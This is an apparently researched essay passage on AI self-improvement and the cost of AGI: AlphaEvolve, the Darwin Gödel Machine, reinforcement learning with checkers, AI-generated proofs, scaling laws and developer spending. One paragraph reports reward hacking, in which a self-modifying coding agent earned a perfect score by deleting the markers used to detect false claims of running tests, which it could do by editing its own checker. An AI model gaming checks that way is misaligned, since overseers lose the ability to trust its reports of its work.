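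AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The reduction grows when a computer splits large matrices into blocks and applies the method repeatedly. For matrices with about a million rows, which take ten rounds, the new method uses about 19% fewer multiplications (1 − (48/49)^10). Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

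The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper of the same name, changes its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their program is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it edit files and run commands. The agent proposes a change to that software, and the changed agent tries to solve real programming tasks. Agents that still work go into an archive, from which the system picks parents for the next round. Even a mediocre agent can become a parent, since its descendants may be better.

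Over 80 rounds, the agents' score on SWE-bench, a set of bugs and feature requests from public software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same while the tools and working methods around it improved, with changes such as better file editing and comparing several attempts before choosing one. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

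In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from claiming to have run tests they hadn't run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. It could do this because it was able to alter part of its own checker. This was a milder form of the cheating Mahoney had feared from a losing chess program.

### What each system received from outside

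| System | Supplied by people | What judged the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Rules, network design, search method | The rules |
| Absolute Zero | A trained language model, three kinds of exercise, one trivial example program | A Python interpreter |
| AlphaEvolve | Trained language models, the problem, a starting program | A scoring function, sometimes including measured running time |
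| Darwin Gödel Machine | A trained language model, the first agent, the programming tasks | The software projects' test suites |

A closed program can contain the rules of Go or a Python interpreter, so checking its attempts against them brings in no outside information. A test suite does bring in outside information, because it records what a software project's developers wanted. So does measuring how fast a program runs on a real chip. Each pass or fail result from such a checker can provide up to one bit of information about the world.

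Suppose a checker can tell whether a program has correctly guessed a hospital ward's night-shift pattern. If there are eight possible patterns, the program needs at most seven guesses to know the right one, because seven failures leave only one possibility. The checker makes this learning automatic, but somebody still had to visit the ward to collect the facts needed to build it.

People also chose the problem in three of the four cases. Absolute Zero chose its own exercises, but only from three kinds that the researchers had defined.

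### New ability or likelier answers?

Reinforcement learning with a checker is now a standard way to train language models for mathematics and programming. It rewards correct attempts instead of the most common ones. Researchers disagree about whether this adds ability or only makes the model give answers it could already find.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

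pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, one attempt has a 1% chance, 100 attempts have a 63% chance, and 1,000 attempts almost always succeed. Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

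In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original "base" models caught up and often overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved every problem the trained model solved and four more.

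Training can raise a model's average success on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves in many attempts. In a hypothetical case, a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Training raises its success on one to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero, so the average for a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%. With 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model solves only one.

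*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives further reason to doubt that a model learns much from the checker. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for correct answers during training raised its score on the MATH-500 test by 29.1 percentage points, but random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, raised it by 21.4. Most of the gain must have come from abilities the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from most other families, however, so the result may not hold in general.

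Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and programming. On some puzzles, the base model failed every attempt and the trained model almost always succeeded. The pass@k gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, pass@128 stayed the same or fell. A base model can fail every attempt because it doesn't know the required answer format, so a jump from zero isn't always a gain in reasoning.

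*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes a model better at simple steps it can already do, and that combining these steps produces solutions the base model never found. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 12% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the trained model would almost certainly solve it at least once, and the base model almost certainly wouldn't, even though it could already do every step.

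But the training problems have to be easy enough for some attempts to succeed. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard training rarely gets past the base model's limit, since the problems just beyond it give no signal. It proposes a curriculum to get around this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests several explanations of the gain from training by altering how a base model answers hard competition problems. Its subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make".

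Much of the dispute is about how many attempts to allow. Allowing unlimited attempts is a flawed test, because a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text. The base model would eventually write any proof, so training could never count as adding ability. Yampolskiy's proof that self-improvement is impossible has the same flaw. In the 20-step example, the base model would need about 730,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding. For anyone who can't run that many, the trained model has an ability that the base model lacks.

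### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems are a better test than competition problems, whose answers are known and may be in a model's training data. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that this proves the new model is more capable only if older models fail at the same task. A mathematician had already got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. Reproducing it may be easier once people know that the conjecture is false, but the objection is the same one Yue and colleagues raised, that an older model might have been sufficient with enough searching.

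On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, and each group counts as one solved problem, each solved problem took about 4,000 ÷ 372 × 3 = 32 hours, including time spent on failed attempts.

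Many of the proofs have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof either passes or fails, so readers don't have to trust the model. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. Lean also can't show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found the solutions in existing papers.

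Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

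It is also unclear how much people contributed. OpenAI says most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). If so, the model did something that people had to do for AlphaEvolve. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

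### A test with the failures included

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark does count failures. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He chose them for difficulty and interest, and included only those whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

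The models had no internet access, but they had Lean's library of existing mathematics, other mathematical software and 476,000 research papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved three more.

One of these was a problem that Erdős posed in 1931. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total, and Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be. If each of n numbers is double the one before, starting from 1, the largest is half of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets in which the largest number is only about 0.22 × 2^n, and Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small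 as you like if the set is large enough.

The answer followed from the rules of arithmetic. A short program could find a proof by listing every possible Lean proof in order of length and checking each one, so by Kolmogorov's measure the proof adds almost no information to the problem. But that search would never finish in practice, and nobody found the answer for 95 years. Astra also seems to have done more than recall one hidden solution. It proved one of the other conjectures in all four attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the four proofs contain three distinct arguments.

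They caution that a solution to an open problem may still combine known techniques, and that experts will need time to judge how new the ideas are. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of training with a checker, because Astra had learned from human mathematics. It does show that computing can start from what people have written down and produce knowledge that nobody supplied.

### What a new proof costs

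Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists the cost of every successful attempt, along with the total spent. The price of a solved problem depends on which failures you count:

| What the price includes | Calculation | Computing per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cheapest successful attempt | None | $47 to $617 |
| The benchmark run | $300 × 68 ÷ 2 | About $10,000 |
| All attempts | $220,000 ÷ 5 | At least $44,000 |

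The $10,000 is also Adamczewski and Bloom's own estimate. The $44,000 is a minimum because the total was "over $220,000". The successful attempts, including repeated solutions to the same problem, cost about $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went on failed attempts. If someone could predict which problems a model was about to solve, the price would fall to a few hundred dollars.

Neither average covers Astra's training, Bloom's time or the centuries of mathematics the model drew on. But requiring a Lean proof makes the test more expensive than ordinary research. OpenAI's disproof of the point-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the disproof relied on.

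Problems with known solutions are much cheaper to solve. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages. Astra solved seven for $36, or about $5 each. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888, so the two extra solutions cost more than $900 each. But thirty experts spent two days grading the answers, work that Epoch AI avoids by using Lean.

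Under Mahoney's method, $44,000 would buy 8,800 hours of dictation at $5 an hour, but people could not have dictated Astra's proofs, because nobody knew them.

The price may already be out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI has given its computing use in hours of ChatGPT Pro, not in dollars. If its newer model needs only tens of hours per solution, new proofs may now cost far less than $44,000. Some of that difference may reflect the choice of problems, since Bloom chose his to be hard and OpenAI's 4,000 varied in difficulty.

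### Do the gains compound?

A program that proves a theorem has learned something, but it hasn't necessarily become better at proving the next one. Recursive self-improvement requires each gain to help produce further gains. Suppose an AI system makes its successor 1% more efficient, and each gain leads to another r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and add up to about 2%. If r is 1, every round brings another 1%. If r stays above 1, the gains grow without limit.

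Google has measured a small example of such feedback. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, made one part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, cutting Gemini's total training time by 1%. Another program AlphaEvolve produced recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity by scheduling work better. These figures are self-reported and show only a first gain, which is not enough to estimate r.

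The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a more direct test. Its designers also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents could not use their new skills to improve their successors. This version made less progress, which suggests that some gains contributed to later ones. But the language model was fixed, which limited how far the agents could improve.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, divides the feedback into separate effects and examines whether together they are strong enough to sustain acceleration, according to a note that two of the nine wrote for METR. The least certain effect is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. Acceleration could fade because data, computing or time for experiments runs short, or because the improvements help only with AI research.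 The two don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates "very loose".

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also reaches no firm conclusion. Strong feedback could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the system improves. In real systems, shortages usually slow such growth long before it becomes extreme. The automation of AI research has only just begun, and nobody knows when shortages would start to slow its growth.

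OpenAI reports in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind its mathematical results began training on 28 August 2026 and had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. The reported pace is remarkable, but it doesn't show how much earlier models helped to build the new one. Two researchers at METR say that AI companies have released useful data on AI's contribution to their research and could release much more.

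Two experiments would do much to settle the dispute. The first would compare a base model with a copy trained by reinforcement learning on the FrontierMath Erdős problems that are still unsolved. Both would use the same Lean checker and the same total amount of computing, including the copy's extra training. If the copy solved several problems across repeated runs and the base model solved none, training would have added ability that the base model could not match by searching. If they did equally well, training would only have shifted computing from searching to learning.

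The second experiment would test whether gains compound over at least four generations of models. Each model would design the training of the next, with the same computing, data and checker every time. Researchers would record how much less computing each generation needed to reach a fixed score on new problems. If the percentage saving stayed the same or grew with each generation, the gains would be compounding. If it kept shrinking, as it did when programs optimised their own source code, the models would be running out of improvements they could find without more data or computing.

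## What scaling trends and actual spending say about the cost

If models can't keep improving on their own, developers have to pay for more data and computing to make progress. Researchers have measured how much models improve as both grow, and one estimate extrapolated from their measurements is that AGI would cost $20 quadrillion, twenty times Mahoney's figure. Company accounts from 2026 show what developers actually pay, which can be compared with such estimates.

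### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to computing, model size and data. For the best-known one, the Chinchilla law of 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a few hundred language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Liu (2023), in *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, gives their formula as

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

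N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the average error per token in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The last term, 1.69, is error that no model can remove, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The other two terms measure the error from having too small a model and too little data.

For the invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, those two terms are 0.074 and 0.094, so it is 0.168 nats above the minimum. Ten times as many parameters would reduce this gap only to 0.128, because the data term would stay the same. Developers therefore increase both together. If they divide their computing in the best way, the gap depends only on the total number of FLOP, C:

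L − 1.69 = 1,070 / C^0.154

Each halving of the gap takes about 90 times as much computing. Mahoney found similarly poor returns in his compression rankings.

### From a Turing test to $20 quadrillion

The formula predicts a model's error rate, not what the model can do. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu at Epoch AI developed a method for estimating capability from the error rate, which Liu (2024) explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*.

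A judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a person would be three times as likely as the machine to write the next word, the odds in favour of a person triple. The judge stops when the odds reach 10 to 1 either way. A judge who knew all the probabilities would on average need

ln 10 / (L − 1.69) tokens

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts its gap at 0.14 nats. This judge would therefore identify it after about 17 tokens. Real judges need more text. Liu assumes they need ten times as much, so GPT-4 could pass for human for about 170 tokens, or 150 words.

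He then treats scientific peer review as a Turing test and says that AGI will have arrived when an AI scientist can pass it. A typical paper has 4,000 words, 27 times as many as GPT-4 can manage. Shrinking the gap by a factor of 27 takes 27^(1/0.153), or about 2 billion, times as much computing. At $10 million for GPT-4, the total cost is $2 × 10^16, or 200 years of world output. If the world devoted half its output to the project and that output grew by 2% a year, the project would take 110 years.

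Liu doesn't expect anyone to try. He concludes that the first AGI will need something other than scaling up GPT, such as better data or a better design.

The sum is extremely sensitive to his assumptions. In his 2023 essay he put GPT-4's training at about $110 million, which would raise the total to $220 quadrillion. The judge's slowness matters far more. Liu estimated it from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time whether their partner was human. That gave a factor between 5 and 14. An internal poll for Epoch AI's version of the model had a median of 53, with 290 at the 85th percentile. The same calculation then gives:

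| How much slower than the ideal judge | How long GPT-4 passes for human | Cost of an AI scientist |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 75 words | $1.6 quintillion |
| 10 times | 150 words | $20 quadrillion |
| 14 times | 210 words | $2 quadrillion |
| 53 times | 800 words | $360 billion |
| 290 times | 4,350 words | No more than GPT-4 |

GPT-4 couldn't do a scientist's job, so the last row either overrates the model or suggests that passing for human is a poor test of ability. Epoch AI assumes that a model nobody can tell from a person must be at least as competent as that person. Even if this is true, a competent model may still be easy to tell from a person. OpenAI's unreleased model has produced new mathematics, and whether its proofs are correct doesn't depend on whether its manuscripts read as if a person wrote them.

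The $20 quadrillion estimate also assumes that algorithms and chips stay at their level around 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If that continues and algorithms improve threefold a year, the price falls to $200 billion in less than eight years. If algorithms improve by only 30% a year, the same fall takes more than seventeen. *Intelligence Test* (2025) extrapolates from AI systems' failure rates and also finds an "astronomical cost". Its estimate allows for better chips, but it is also for scaling up current technology.

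### Forecasts of training cost, and what happened

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a more modest extrapolation in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022). He estimated the cost of training a system that could work as an above-average employee in many remote jobs, which he guessed would need at least 10 to 100 trillion parameters. A model ten times as large takes ten times as much computing per token, and under the Chinchilla law it also needs about ten times as many tokens, so training cost grows with the square of model size. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, which has about a fifth of a trillion parameters, he arrived at $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion. He thought a system that cost more than $100 billion to train might never be built.

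On the earlier example chip, which rents for $2 an hour, the same two models would cost about $5.6 billion and $560 billion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of parameters, which Barak could estimate only from benchmark trends and a loose comparison with the brain.

In February 2024, reports appeared that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted $7 trillion, largely to expand the supply of chips. Alexander explained the request on Astral Codex Ten by extrapolating from the costs of earlier models. GPT-2 had cost $40,000, GPT-3 $4 million and GPT-4 $100 million, and an unreliable estimate put GPT-5 at $2.5 billion. If each generation cost 30 times as much as the last, GPT-6 would cost $75 billion and GPT-7 about $2 trillion, and GPT-8 would be impossible without help from GPT-7.

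He also expected text to run out. GPT-6 would need hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he doubted that all the world's books, messages and videos would amount to 100 trillion. Liu's AI scientist would need about 340 quadrillion tokens. Paying 8 billion people $5 an hour to dictate that much text would cost about $140 trillion, less than 1% of Liu's computing bill.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to keep up that pace. But GPT-5 reversed the trend, a few months after the very large GPT-4.5 disappointed people in early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't test the $75 billion figure, because Alexander was estimating the cost of a jump in scale, regardless of what OpenAI named the model.

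Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the record cost of a training run. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. No known run has cost even one-eightieth of $75 billion.

A tenfold rise in a little over three years means the cost doubled each year. Epoch AI gives a faster trend, with training cost growing 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold a year since 2020. Over the same period, that would have multiplied the cost by about 65. The two figures cover different periods and different models, and developers publish so little about their newest models that the record may be out of date.

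In 2023, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* forecast when a training run would first cost $233 billion, or 1% of US output. Extending the trend gave 2032. The author's best guess, which allowed for a slowdown, was 2040, with a 90% range from 2033 to 2062. Starting from $500 million in 2026, the cost would reach that level in 2031 if it grew 3.5 times a year and in 2035 if it doubled each year, so neither forecast looks far wrong so far.

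### The experiments behind the final run

These prices cover only the final training run, the one that produces the model customers use. Before it, developers run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share at three companies:

| Company | Spending on computing for research and development | Share for final runs |
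|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

At these companies, research and development cost four to ten times as much as the final runs. A competitor that knows which ideas worked can skip many of the experiments, so the first AGI could cost several times as much as the second. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their figures. MiniMax's higher share fits it, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to tell.

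The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 30% of its rated speed, it could perform 10^28 FLOP, Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, in about 260 days. The computation for Liu's AI scientist would take it almost three million years.

### What running a capable system costs

Even if training is affordable, the finished system could be too expensive to use. Barak estimated that a person speaks about 10,000 tokens an hour. A model would also have to produce tokens for its thinking and try several answers before choosing one, which he thought would raise the number to between 100,000 and a million. At the prices and speeds of 2022, a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour, and one with 100 trillion would cost ten times as much. He doubted that a system costing $1,000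 an hour would replace many workers.

Much of that price came from real systems running below a chip's rated speed. Running a 10-trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token, so a million tokens would cost only about $11 on the example chip at its rated speed.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reached much higher figures. They set a demanding standard in which AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour, including computing, robots and a share of the training cost. They estimated a 0.4% chance of meeting this standard by 2043 by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding wars and pandemics.

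The least likely condition, at 16%, is that the computing needed to match one worker becomes cheap enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that one neuron does as much as an artificial network of about a thousand units, and that it computes about 100 times a second whether to fire, including the times it does not. They therefore estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. At $2.50 an hour per H100 chip, running a machine that fast would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. Training it would have cost between $700 billion and $70 quadrillion.

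The price would have to fall by a factor of at least 100,000. They expected chips to contribute a factor of 10 to 100 over fifteen years, and the rest to come from software that does the work with less computing than a brain. At the rate they measured for Nvidia's chips, 27% a year, performance per dollar would grow about 38-fold in fifteen years. At Epoch AI's newer rate of 49%, it would grow about 400-fold, though a few years of data aren't enough to tell whether that pace will last.

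Even if cheap computing were certain instead of 16% likely, the forecast's overall probability would rise only to 2.5%. The forecast also includes a 60% chance of cheap, capable robots and a 40% chance that machines learn jobs faster than people do. A robot chef that has to learn by baking a hundred soufflés one after another, for example, needs as long as a human chef. A reader interested only in intellectual work can leave out the robots, and much of the rest matters only for the date.

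Current spending is hard to reconcile with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate of running costs, at least for the work that AI already does. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If an hour of useful work took as much computing as their estimate for the brain, that money would have bought about 31,000 hours, even after three years of cheaper chips. That is about what sixteen full-time employees work in a year. Yet nearly 12,000 organisations were each spending at least $100,000 a year on Anthropic's products, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

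Claude therefore does work that people will pay for, using far less computing than they estimated the brain uses. This doesn't contradict their forecast, because they expected impressive systems that would still fall short of doing nearly everything.

Replacing workers would also take many chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier model as agents at once. An agent can work 8,760 hours a year and a person about 2,000. If each agent hour replaced an hour of human work, these agents could do the work of 145 to 750 million people, or 5% to 25% of a workforce of three billion. Epoch AI thinks billions of agents could run at once if they used efficient open models. There would then be enough chips, and what the agents can do would limit automation.

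### How much of the money goes to building better models

Data-centre spending should not all be counted as the price of AGI, though it is often quoted that way. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* projected that hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres, would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI, so the 2026 total would pay for building about twenty of them. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the money goes on future leases, power contracts and maintenance.

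Much of the capacity also belongs to companies that aren't trying to build the most capable models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, published on 26 October 2026, gives the clearest view of one developer's spending. Tom's Hardware divides the company's computing bill for the first half of the year as follows:

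| Use | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $640 million | At most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |

The last two rows are partly the outlet's estimates, because Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides its computing between training, research and serving. Internal use includes employees' ordinary work with Claude, and some research is meant to make existing models cheaper or safer, so less than 66% may have gone towards a more general system.

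If the shares Denain and Wu found also apply to Anthropic, its final training runs accounted for $570 million to $1.3 billion of the $5.93 billion. If the five leading developers use half the world's AI computing and spend it as Anthropic does, about a third of the total goes to research and training, and 3% to 8% goes to final runs. Companies may differ a lot, but the cost of training an AGI is much less than the industry's investment.

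### Spending plans and who pays

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Estimates of what Anthropic has promised to spend on compute vary because its IPO filing leaves out the total. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the figure at up to $567 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a MarketWatch calculation of up to $807 billion, which combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen. It also cites an earlier Reuters report of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic would have to pay even if it didn't use the capacity.

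Only some of the money is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. It will pay for serving customers as well as for research. Even if Anthropic spent $800 billion on a single training run at the example chip's price, it would get about 1.4 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly 1/28,000 of the compute Liu's AI scientist would need.

Other plans for the next few years are large, but not on Liu's scale. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about two and a half times that of Colossus 2. It also thinks current trends in training will probably continue until 2030.

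Whether they can continue depends on who pays. Alexander compared AI investment to an epidemic, in that spending keeps growing if each generation of models earns or saves enough to fund the next, and dies out otherwise. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. Customers have therefore covered most of the cost of building its models so far.

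But the plans assume much more growth. Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. The hyperscalers' investment was also on track to exceed the cash from their ordinary business in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan for recursive self-improvement, which the company considers necessary to keep up with its rivals. If that works, better algorithms could make some of the promised computing unnecessary, or make it far more valuable.

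### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Spending on the best models can rise while the price of any particular ability falls. Chips and algorithms improve every year, so developers can reproduce last year's model for less. Most of them use the saving to train a larger one. If the computing used for training grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more of it each year, as Epoch AI's figures indicate, spending has to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

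GPT-3 shows how much the price of a fixed ability depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. It took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train and cost about $4 million in 2020. On the example chip, the same training would cost about $175,000. A developer in 2026 could also use six years of better methods, but estimates of how much these have improved differ widely:

| Algorithmic progress | Improvement over six years | Cost of matching GPT-3 |
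|---|---|---|
| None | None | $175,000 |
| 30% a year (Cotra in 2020) | 5-fold | $36,000 |
| Tenfold every five years (Alexander in 2024) | 16-fold | $11,000 |
| Threefold a year (Alexander in 2026) | 729-fold | $240 |

Among the price estimates that allow for better methods, the highest is 150 times the lowest. Over a ten-year forecast, the same disagreement about how fast methods improve grows to a factor of more than 4,000. Part of the disagreement reflects a real difference, because methods have improved faster at the frontier than on easy tasks.

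Customers care about the price of a finished job, which can fall more slowly than the price of a token. Suppose tokens become ten times cheaper, but a new model writes five times as many per attempt and succeeds only half the time on the harder jobs people now give it. The price per finished job hasn't changed. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. Cost per task is a better measure than token price, but this figure comes from the seller and depends on which tasks the company chose.

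Axios calls the overall result a Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that total spending on it rises. The price of old abilities can therefore fall while the cost of new ones rises. The first system to reach AGI could also be very expensive, and a copy of its abilities could be quite cheap a few years later.

### What would show an estimate to be wrong

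Current figures support an estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model's final training run and several times as much for the research behind it. Nobody has shown that any of these models can do most intellectual work as well as people, so the figures don't set an upper limit on the cost of AGI. Liu's $20 quadrillion would be wrong as a forecast if a model that cost less than, say, $10 billion regularly wrote papers that passed peer review in several sciences. Barak's $50 billion would be too high if such a model also did most remote jobs better than the average employee. Cotra's lifetime anchor, one of the low estimates, would be too low for current methods if developers used 10^29 FLOP on one run, ten times the anchor's median, and the resulting model still couldn't do those jobs.

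The running-cost figures are evidence that AI can do some office and programming work for less than human wages, but not yet that it can replace whole occupations at that price. A fair test would give the same long assignments to AI agents and professionals, and include the cost of failed attempts and of people checking the results. If agents completed nearly all the assignments for less than $25 per hour of human work replaced, intellectual work would need far less than 10^20 FLOP/s. If the price per finished assignment rose steeply with its length, we could infer little about the cost of replacing an employee from today's low token prices.

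Automating all human labour is the hardest of the three to price, because no company publishes what it costs to teach a system each workplace's habits. The $770 billion that hyperscalers planned to invest in 2026 is less than a thousandth of Mahoney's quadrillion, and little of it pays for collecting what people know, by far his largest item. In the version of his estimate where everyone shares 99% of what they know, each worker would need about 280 hours to explain the rest. Employers could measure this by recording how many hours their staff spend instructing and correcting an AI system before it can take over a job. If a few hours were enough in most workplaces, even the $11 trillion version would be far too high. If each new workplace still required hundreds of hours, however capable the models became, cheaper computing would barely reduce the total.
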